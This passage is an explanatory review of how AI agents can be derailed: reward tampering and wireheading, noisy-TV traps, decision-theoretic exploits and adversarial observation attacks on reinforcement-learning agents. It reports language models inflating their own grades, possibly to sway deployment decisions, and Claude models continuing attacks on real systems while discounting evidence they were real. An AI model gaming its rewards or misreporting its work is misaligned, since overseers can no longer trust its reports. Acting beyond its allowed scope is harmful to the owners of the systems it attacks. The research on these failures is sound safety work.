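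This kind of agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent without one will have much simpler problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. That is a fair defence of the design, but an outsider could still deceive the agent. An agent that cares about the real state of its accounts would not forge a message saying that they balance, but it could believe one forged by someone else.

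It is also hard to specify a precise model-based goal for something as vague as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to combine such goals with the convenience of rewards. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function that it is supposed to maximise. For example, a chess program might start without knowing which positions count as wins and work this out from a referee's rewards.

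This isn't enough by itself, because if the program rewires its sensor to always report a win, it will receive a reward of 1 and infer that the board position is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does, so it has just as much reason to wirehead.

They therefore add a constraint based on two sets of probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will see reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the state deserves reward r, averaged over the utility functions the agent still considers possible. The agent may take an action only if the two agree, for every possible reward, in every state the action might lead to. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the chess program doesn't know which positions are good, so it gives each reward a C-probability of one third. With a rewired sensor,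 the B-probability of seeing a 1 would be 100%, so the constraint rules out the rewiring without the designer having to list which actions count as tampering.

Under this constraint, the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and possible utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. It still learns from the rewards that it does receive.

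The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify the agent's starting beliefs about utility robustly. They also assume that the reward signal is truthful unless the agent itself chooses to tamper with it, which excludes the attacker relevant here, someone else who corrupts the signal. Such an attacker could teach the agent that its owners wanted it to be idle, and the agent would then do nothing because it believed that was what they wanted.

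### The noisy TV

Randomness can also distract an agent, even without tampering. When rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one, so designers sometimes add a bonus for curiosity. A common version trains the agent to predict what it will see next and rewards it for wrong predictions, which usually mean it has found something new.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this bonus in 54 environments, most of them video games. Agents that received no reward except the bonus made progress in many of the games, and one got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms, with the agent in the first and a reward of 1 in the last. Agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the reward every time, while agents without it never found the reward.

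The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed the agent's learning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* (2018) compares an agent trapped by such a television to a gambler at a slot machine.

The trap works because some things stay surprising no matter how often the agent sees them. Suppose each press of the button switches the television to one of eight channels at random. Even an agent that understands the television perfectly can't predict the next channel, so each press gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise. A corridor is also surprising at first, but the agent soon learns what is round the corner, and the bonus falls towards 0.

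When Burda and colleagues ran the experiment for long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television. The damage happened during training, as it did with the agents that learned to end their episodes early, so random images might have little effect on an agent that has finished training.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem emerged in 1991, soon after the first work on curiosity rewards, and the first proposed solution was to reward improvements in the agent's predictions rather than prediction errors. Static never becomes easier to predict, so it would earn no reward. However, measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, which makes the method hard to use at scale.

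Another approach changes what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and two colleagues feed each observation to a neural network with fixed random weights, and train a second network to predict the first one's output. The agent earns a bonus when the prediction error is high. Because the first network always gives the same output for the same image, the error stays high only where the agent has seen few similar images. In Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game for learning agents, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. A television that kept showing unfamiliar pictures would presumably still attract such an agent, because the bonus rewards unfamiliarity.

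*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that most methods that reward prediction error still learn deterministic models, which can limit these methods in random environments.

### Telling noise from knowledge

The original knowledge-seeking agent worked properly only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. There, every surprise rules out some hypothesis, so looking for surprises is a good way to learn, but in a random environment many surprises teach the agent nothing. This is why a curious agent, which is a kind of knowledge-seeker, can spend a long time watching static on a noisy television, despite the claim that knowledge-seekers resist delusion. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

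In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) repair the design by making the agent maximise how much it expects its observations to change its beliefs, rather than how unpredictable those observations are.

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Both say that a coin is fair, but one says that a door is locked and the other that it is open. Tossing the coin and trying the door each have two equally likely outcomes, so each delivers one bit of surprise. After the toss, the agent still considers the hypotheses equally likely, so it has gained no information about which is true. After trying the door, it knows which is true, so it has gained one bit. An agent that seeks surprise values the coin and the door equally at first, but once it has tried the door it prefers the coin forever, because it already knows whether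 the door is locked. An agent that seeks information tries the door and ignores the coin.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like these, tested this in a small grid world with a tile that produced random observations next to the agent's starting position. The two agents that sought surprise stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the one that sought information explored normally.

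Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. An outsider therefore can't occupy the agent with noise, but could try using real information irrelevant to its owner's interests, such as an enormous archive of weather records, which the agent would correctly find informative. The agent resists delusion partly because learning is its only goal, but an agent built for a job such as reconciling invoices needs other goals too.

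### Language models that grade themselves

Language models now often evaluate their own work during training, which gives them something close to a delusion box. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when a model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward.

They first prove a simple result about an agent that can always take an action that sets its reward to 1, while honest work earns at most m per step, where m is below 1. Taking that action now, instead of working for a step, gains the agent at least 1 − m, however much it cares about the future. This agrees with Ring and Orseau's threshold, because an agent that is certain it has a box has P = 1, which is above 1 / (2 − r) for any r below 1.

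The experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, the reward was based on an external score of the model's answer. In a second condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same grading prompt, so any difference between them came from using the grade as the reward.

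On the summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 when it set its own grade, while the external score stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, reward and score both settled at about 0.20, so the model could have learned to write much better summaries.

Letting the models set their own reward explains only part of the grade inflation. On summaries, their grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on average when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect. The models were therefore overconfident to begin with, and control over the reward added about 0.37. The inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 when grades set the reward, perhaps because the right answer there is clearer.

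Wireheading didn't always stop a model from doing its task, either. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks when it set its own reward, but Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward and pursue both. They also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even if they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it. Their experiment wasn't designed to detect that, and much larger models might behave differently.

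This is evidence that a language model can learn to wirehead, but the researchers had to give it control of its reward for hundreds of rounds of training, which an outsider can't do to a finished model. The habit could still matter after training if the agent decides when its work is good enough. An agent that had learned to give full marks to poor summaries might declare a half-finished job complete, and an outsider could then make it stop early with little effort.

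## Decision problems that trap a capable reasoner

An agent with sensible goals and accurate rewards could still fail because of a flaw in how it reasons about its choices. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020, revised 2023) proposes that even a superintelligent agent could have a flaw that leads to obviously bad decisions in a few unusual situations and does almost no harm elsewhere. Casper calls this the Achilles heel hypothesis. If it is true, an outsider who knew about the flaw might be able to stop the agent by creating one of those situations.

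A flaw has to meet four conditions to count as an Achilles heel. Implantability means designers can introduce it, directly or through training. Stability means it stays in the system over time. Impairment means it causes failures in certain niche situations, and subtlety means it does little or no harm in typical ones. A subtle flaw could go undetected in ordinary testing, because the agent would do well on tasks that didn't involve the trap.

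Casper surveys nine candidates. One is corrigibility, a willingness to accept shutdown and correction, which Casper admits doesn't quite fit the definition. Three are ways of making decisions: evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, and "updateful" reasoning, in which an agent replans from its current situation and so can't keep a commitment it would have liked to make earlier. Two concern what an agent infers from its own existence. One of these is the belief that it lives in a simulation, and the other is a set of assumptions that lead to bad bets in puzzles where someone wakes up without knowing how often they have woken before. The last three are mishandling infinite futures, refusing to assign probabilities without data, and trusting certain proofs about one's own actions.

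### A game the agent expects to win

Newcomb's problem shows how causal and evidential reasoning differ. A very reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence about what the boxes contain. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the reasoner expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A causal reasoner counts only what its choice can cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so it takes both, which always pays $1,000 more than taking one.

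The causal reasoner usually ends up with less money, but its choice can be defended as the best one available. Casper describes a predictor game in which that defence is harder to make. The predictor assigns a payoff of −1 to the box it expects the agent to choose and 3 to the other. An agent that thinks each box is equally likely to hold the 3 expects to gain ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 from either box. If the predictor is always right, the agent loses 1 in every round and still expects to gain in the next.

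Casper's agent agrees to play before it picks a box, so a careful causal reasoner might predict its own pick and the resulting loss, and decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, rule this out by making entry and choice a single decision. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 only 25% of the time, so it is worth $0.75 on average and the buyer loses an average of $0.25.

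The causal buyer instead reasons that at most one box is empty, so the two probabilities of finding money add up to at least 100%, and at least one box has a probability of 50% or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, a profit of at least $0.50. The buyer understands the rules, and as soon as it has paid, it agrees that its box is probably empty.

Foreseeing the loss can lead the buyer to accept a smaller but certain one. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20, even though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

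The seller can profit with any prediction accuracy above 50%, not just 75%, if she adjusts the prize. At 60% accuracy, she could offer $2.25 instead of $3. The buyer would then expect a profit of at least $0.125 but lose $0.10 on average.

Randomness helps, as it does in matching pennies. A buyer who chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict finds money half the time, which makes the original offer profitable. But orthodox causal reasoning never requires the buyer to toss a coin, and a seller who sees the buyer doing so can respond by emptying the boxes.

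Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to avoid the loss. An evidential reasoner declines to buy. So does a causal reasoner that uses several sets of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them. Planning the whole week in advance saves the $0.20 but doesn't prevent the loss when there is only one decision to make.

Evidential reasoners are open to a different trap, which needs only a message. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI trader that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. A researcher known for honesty, who has the trader's code, writes to it that either it will pay the researcher a large sum or the scandal is real, but not both. An evidential reasoner would pay any sum below $150 million, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A causal reasoner would refuse, because paying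 has no effect on whether the scandal is real.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to avoid the failures of both. The agent treats its choice as the output of a calculation that an accurate predictor has also worked through, and picks the output that would lead to the best results. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and doesn't pay blackmailers of this kind. However, no theory is safe from every predictor. Casper points out that a sufficiently powerful one could destroy any agent that used a particular theory.

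Some philosophers and statisticians don't regard causal reasoning as a flaw. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it gives the right answer in every Newcomb scenario once the scenario is described concretely. Neal accepts that it can produce unstable decisions in an insurance variant where the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, but argues that reasonable ways of settling them lead to a sensible choice, and that nobody could set up this variant by realistic means. Simulating an agent's thoughts is much more realistic when the agent is a program, because anyone with the code can run a copy.

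The predictor game costs an agent money but doesn't halt it. It would neutralise an agent that needed the money for its task, or that kept playing instead of working.

### How language models answer these problems

A language-model agent would be vulnerable to the predictor game only if it reasoned causally, and leading models mostly don't when asked about Newcomb's problem. In *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* (2025), an informal test, every model took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) put the question to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all of them took one box. The post also cites a December 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, who found that one-boxing was more common in models that were more capable and understood decision theory better.

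The 2026 test included a problem that simple evidential reasoners get wrong. The models had to imagine that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Refusing to smoke would be evidence of not having the gene, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. Six models chose to smoke, and the seventh declined to give a personal answer. Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking, and some of the models mentioned it by name.

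These answers may not reflect a settled way of reasoning. When the test cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box then yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so even an evidential reasoner should take both. Grok worked out roughly these figures and still took one box. The post interprets this as a sign of principle, but Grok could equally have learned the famous answer. Comments on the 2025 test suggest the second explanation, because some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the forum LessWrong but unusual among philosophers. Both tests were small, and the 2026 post describes itself as an exploration.

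DTBench, a more systematic benchmark from Redwood Research, tests understanding separately from preference. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. A model can therefore do well at predicting what a causal reasoner would do without being one. The most recent of these studies, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), uses Newcomb-like questions to measure how similarly two models reason. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. The study finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate with each other.

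The Newcomb questions in all these tests are hypothetical. A model that takes one box in a quiz might still accept a bad offer in the middle of a long task. If it did, the seller could probably predict its choice easily, since most of the models in Foster's experiment nearly always picked the first option.

### Rewards that always look better later

A procrastination trap comes closer to stopping an agent than a predictor does, because the agent keeps waiting for a better moment to act. In Casper's simplest example, an agent has a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step. The agent can collect all of it, or give up a fixed amount of utility to keep the reservoir for another step. Suppose the reservoir holds 10 and the agent gives up 1 each time it waits. Collecting now yields 10, and collecting after one more step yields 20 − 1 = 19. Waiting another step looks better at every later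 step too, so an agent that assumes an endless future keeps giving up utility and never collects.

Casper also describes a version with coin flips. The agent starts with $2 and can quit with its winnings at any time. Each head multiplies the winnings by more than 2, while a tail on turn k wipes them out and costs the agent a further k dollars. If the multiplier is 3, the first flip is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 1 = $2.50 on average, more than the $2 from quitting. Every later flip looks worthwhile too. But the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten flips, and if it never quits, it is certain to lose eventually.

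Discounting prevents endless waiting only if it is steep enough. If each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, a reservoir that doubles every step still grows by 80% per step in discounted value. The agent would prefer to collect only if the weight fell by more than half at each step.

A limit on the total reward rules out endless doubling, but an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can still wait forever. Suppose acting at step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n. The reward never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step always increases it slightly. If the agent also discounts rewards by a tenth per step, it does best by acting at step 4, so a limit and discounting together remove this trap.

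Casper connects the problem to temporal-difference learning, a common method in which an agent estimates the value of each situation partly from its estimate for the next one. If expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them, these estimates never converge. An attacker would still have to convince the agent that the growth was real and would continue. A deadline would limit the damage, though an agent that expected better data every minute might do nothing until just before the deadline.

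### Proofs about one's own actions

Some of the traps rely on Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. This can cause problems for an agent that reasons by formal proof when X is a statement about what the agent will do.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and whenever it finds a proof that it will take a certain action, it takes that action. Because the agent can read its own code, it can prove that if "I take the $5" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that it takes the $5. Once it finds that proof, it takes the $5, even though the argument doesn't show that $5 is better than $10.

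This is a spurious proof, and similar reasoning works for any action. The first proof the agent encounters determines what it does, and Casper notes that it doesn't matter whether the agent finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it. An outsider could therefore halt this kind of agent by giving it a proof that it halts.

Casper takes a proposed solution from a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in which the agent is willing to defy such proofs. If it ever finds a proof that it will take some action, it takes a different action. An agent with this policy can't prove that it would act as the proof predicts, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. The agent doesn't have to defy the spurious proof, because that proof no longer exists.

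An agent with this defence can still fail at the troll bridge. It wants to cross a river and can swim, which is worth 0, or use a bridge, which is worth +1 if it gets across. An all-knowing troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a contradiction in its logic or a random experiment. Suppose the agent compares what it can prove about each option and picks the better one. It can then reason as follows:

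1. Suppose I can prove that the bridge blows up if I cross.
2. I would then cross only if my logic had also given me a conflicting proof that crossing was worthwhile, so my crossing would mean that my logic was inconsistent.
3. Crossing because of inconsistent logic is a bad reason, so the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. So if "the bridge blows up if I cross" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so I should swim.

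The agent swims no matter how small the danger is. In one of Casper's examples, the explosion is a loss of only 0.0001, and the agent initially assigns it a probability of 0.0001. By that estimate crossing is worth almost 1, but the agent acts on the proof instead. An outsider who could attach similar conditions to every useful action might leave the agent with nothing to do, but would need a troll that could read the agent's reasons.

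Demski's proposed solution, as Casper describes it, separates two questions that the agent has been treating as one: what it would conclude if it learned that it had crossed, and what would happen if it crossed. If the agent can keep its original estimate as the answer to the second question, it could have a good reason to cross even under the supposition in step 1. Crossing would no longer show that its logic was inconsistent, so step 2 fails and the agent can cross.

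A real agent can check only a limited number of proofs, but this doesn't necessarily protect it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. A bigger obstacle for an attacker is that the attack requires a target that chooses its actions by formal proof. Current language-model agents don't work this way, and one that read a proof of its own halting could treat it like any other text.

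### Believing in a simulation

Casper expects an agent to be more cooperative if it believes it is in a simulation. If it also believes that the people running the simulation will end it if the agent misbehaves, then it believes there is an off-switch it can't reach. For example, an agent told to make people happy might force pleasure on them, but it would hold back if it expected its simulators to disapprove.

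An early general AI might come to believe on its own that it may be in a simulation, by reasoning that developers would simulate many systems like it before they built one. Developers could encourage the belief by teaching it such arguments. The belief's effect would depend on the agent's goals, a point Casper takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose an agent is 50% sure it is in a simulation. Behaving well earns it 0.9 either way, while misbehaving earns 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation. Misbehaving is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent behaves. But if misbehaving in the real world could earn it a million, the agent would misbehave even if it were 99% sure it was in a simulation.

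The belief may also weaken. If no simulator ever intervenes, the agent gradually gains evidence that none exists, much as the survivor in Martin and colleagues' model stops expecting to die.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that their instructions described as simulations with no internet access. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. When investigators made that evidence clearer in later reruns, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous.

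An agent's response depends on what it thinks the simulation is for. Casper's agent believes that a simulator is watching and will punish anything that would be wrong in the real world. An agent that believes it is in a test where nobody can get hurt may think that the people watching want it to complete the exercise by any available means. In the example above, misbehaving would then earn 1 in the simulation as well as in the real world, so the agent would always misbehave.

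The models were asked to attack something in these exercises and were not threatened with punishment, so this was not a direct test of Casper's proposal. Still, the results suggest that telling an agent it is in a simulation may not stop it, because the agent might conclude that its actions don't matter. And if the models' stated belief was partly a rationalisation for continuing, as Anthropic suspects, controlling what an agent believes about simulations may not be enough to control its actions.

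### Why a trap might not hold

Casper accepts that an agent may be able to correct a flaw it understands, and notes that access to the paper itself could help. An agent that suspected its owners of using a false belief in simulators to control it could revise the belief. Understanding helps less in the predictor game, where Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer knows it will regret its purchase and buys anyway. A causal reasoner that expected to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite its code in advance to take one box, but it takes both if the predictor has already filled them. An attacker would therefore have to act before the agent could prepare.

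The flaw may also disappear when an agent builds a successor or passes work to another program. If special training introduced the flaw, a successor trained differently may not have it, and could also lack a trigger planted in training. Casper concludes that most of the nine flaws are not stable by default in systems that create other agents. This is a serious concession because stability is one of the four conditions, and because people would most want to be able to stop agents that can build successors.

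Most of these traps also require the agent to follow the rules. A powerful agent could refuse the seller's terms and open both boxes by force. Casper suggests rewarding agents for following such rules. This should be easier than giving them good values in general, but it is still difficult. A developer who managed it could presumably also reward the agent for halting on request, which would make the trap unnecessary.

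The agent takes each bad bet because it hopes for a reward, so Casper points out that bribing it with a real reward could produce the same behaviour more simply. A trap has the advantage of draining the agent's resources while using few of the attacker's, but a bribe doesn't need a predictor and works whichever decision theory the agent uses.

In the comments on Casper's post about the paper *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, one reader suggests keeping "philosophical landmines" secret as a last defence against a hostile AI, and gives them around a 0.1% chance of working. Another replies that an AI that could get stuck on such puzzles would probably do so without any help, so AIs that don't get stuck are more worrying. This is a good objection for puzzles an agent would think of on its own, such as whether it is in a simulation, but a weaker one for the predictor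 game, which an agent may never face unless someone sets it up.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a general argument that advanced AI will not be exploitable at all. According to this argument, developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a competent agent can't be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. Advanced AI should therefore avoid such losses and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The standard derivation of expected utility relies on four axioms about preferences, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates the axiom of continuity.

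Continuity means, roughly, that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome for the chance of a better one. Bales describes an agent that won't, and would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. If such an agent regarded stopping as safe, any message that convinced it that its task carried even a minute risk of catastrophe would halt it. But almost every action carries some such risk, so the agent would rarely get anything done, and it would not meet Casper's requirement that the flaw be subtle.

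Even an agent that satisfied all four axioms could lose the predictor game. Oesterheld and Conitzer's causal buyer maximises expected utility, calculated by its own method, and still pays for a box that is probably empty. The pressure to make agents competent will mostly remove flaws that harm their performance in ordinary work, which subtle flaws seldom do.

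## Altered observations and hostile opponents in simulated control tasks

Neural networks can have subtle flaws like these even if nobody plants them. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers found that agents that were very good at a video game or at controlling a simulated robot could fail badly after tiny changes to their input. An opponent could also cause this just by moving its body in odd ways. The agents were small networks trained for a single task, so the numbers don't carry over to today's language-model agents, but the experiments directly tested how much an attacker gains from controlling what an agent observes.

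### Small changes to every pixel

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied them in image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried them on agents that play Atari games from the screen image. They calculated the change to each image with the fast gradient sign method:

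η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, θ is the network's weights, and y is the network's probabilities for the possible actions. J is a number that rises as the network's most probable action becomes less likely. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower J. The method uses only this sign, and moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises J.

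The changes add up because there are so many pixels. These agents received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the score of an action is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01. Moving every number by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the score by about 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.002.

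Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms to play four games. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 disappears when a computer stores the image in the usual way. No human could see the change, but an attacker couldn't make it by altering the picture on a screen. They would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software.

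A second version of the attack makes large, visible changes to a few pixels. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one. For the same total amount of change, this version harmed the agent's performance the most.

The attacker didn't always need the agent's weights. Huang and colleagues also calculated changes to the observations using a different agent trained on the same game. These changes still lowered the target's score significantly in most games, even when the two agents had learned by different algorithms. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the target.

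### Choosing the moment and the destination

Altering every frame is conspicuous and often pointless. In Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only at moments when the agent's choice seemed to matter. They measured this by the gap between its most and least likely actions:

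c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02, the gap is 0.88, and a mistake would probably lower its score a lot. If its probabilities range only from 0.30 to 0.35, the gap is 0.05 and the attacker can wait. When the gap exceeded a threshold, the attack altered the image to make the agent take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

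Lin and colleagues also tried to lure an agent to a state of the attacker's choice. Their attack sampled 2,000 action sequences and used a model to predict the video frames that would follow from each. It kept the 400 sequences whose predicted outcomes were closest to the target and repeated the search around those. It then altered the current image so that the agent would take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from wherever the agent ended up.

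In three of the five games, the attack reached its targets within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies make the screen hard to predict.

A luring attack could in principle stop an agent by leading it to a dead end or to the end of its episode. Lin and colleagues didn't test this. They generated their targets by taking random actions from the agent's current state, which guaranteed that the agent could reach them. An attacker who wanted a dead end would need one nearby and would have to control what the agent saw all the way there.

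### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined these attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. A reinforcement-learning task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. The attacker picks an observation ν(s) from this set, and the agent chooses its action as if ν(s) were the real state, but the action takes effect in s. In the experiments, B(s) contained every observation in which no number differed from its true value by more than ε.

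If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Anyone who can run the agent many times can therefore train an attacker without access to the agent's internals.

The paper includes an example with three states and two actions, in which an attacker neutralises an agent that is perfect at its task. Without the attack, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step by leaving the first state and then moving back and forth between the other two. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a total discounted reward of 100. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other. It shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is anywhere else. The agent then takes the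 wrong action every time and earns nothing. If it starts in the first state, it stays there forever, because it always observes the second state and acts accordingly.

An agent that tosses a coin between the two actions in every state earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 50. The attacker can't harm it, because it ignores its observations. An agent that always takes the first action earns a total of 100 if it starts in the second or third state and 0 if it starts in the first. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, at least among policies that react only to the current observation.

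Memory can help an agent withstand altered observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a grid with a target and several traps. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. The agent's policy was an exact table, so the failure didn't come from flaws in a neural network. A controller with eight memory states, calculated for this particular attacker, earned an almost perfect reward, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

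### What robust training guarantees and costs

The 2020 paper also limits how much reward the worst attacker can take away. Let D be the largest change that any permitted observation can make to the agent's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1. The agent's loss of value in any state is then at most

α × D, where α = 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign)

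An agent that acts in nearly the same way on all nearby observations therefore can't lose much reward. The robust training method penalizes changes in the agent's actions, and it calculates the penalty by searching the nearby observations, B(s), for the one that changes the actions most.

The guarantee is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards run from 0 to 1, α is 19,802, although the agent's total value can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.5%. It is a good reason to use the penalty, but it rarely guarantees much about a particular agent.

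Zhang and colleagues got a stronger guarantee in some Atari games by proving, frame by frame, that no permitted change could alter the agent's action. They allowed each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. In the test runs, they could prove this for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in Bank Heist, and 47.5% in RoadRunner. Under attack, an ordinary Pong agent went from winning 21–0 to losing 21–0, while the robust agent still won 21–0. But the proofs cover only the runs tested, so a game that started differently would need new ones.

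In a simulated humanoid walking task, the strongest attack cut an ordinary agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. The best robust agent earned 6,074 under attack and 6,624 without one, so robust training helped even when there was no attack.

Making other agents robust lengthened their training or lowered their scores. Training an Atari agent took 40 to 50 hours on one graphics card instead of 15, and the robust Freeway agent scored 30 instead of 34. In the 2021 paper, robust training cut the normal reward in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from 7,117 to 3,632. A simpler defence, which only attacks the agent during training, did much worse. One version left Hopper, the one-legged robot, with a normal reward of 174 instead of 3,168.

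In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reduced this loss in performance by alternating between training the agent and training an attacker against it. When they also gave the agent a memory and applied the earlier penalty, it scored 6,157 on HalfCheetah normally and 4,806 under the strongest attack.

All of these defences assume that the attacker stays within B(s), which the designer chooses. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the best defences based on diffusion models (a kind of image generator) can blunt an attack that stays within ε, even if ε is large. The paper instead uses a diffusion model to make the attack. The defence in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) explicitly excludes attacks of this kind, which change what an image means and go beyond ε. It also assumes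 that the agent knows ε, or an upper limit on it, while learning, but an attacker who can draw a convincing fake ball need not stay within that limit.

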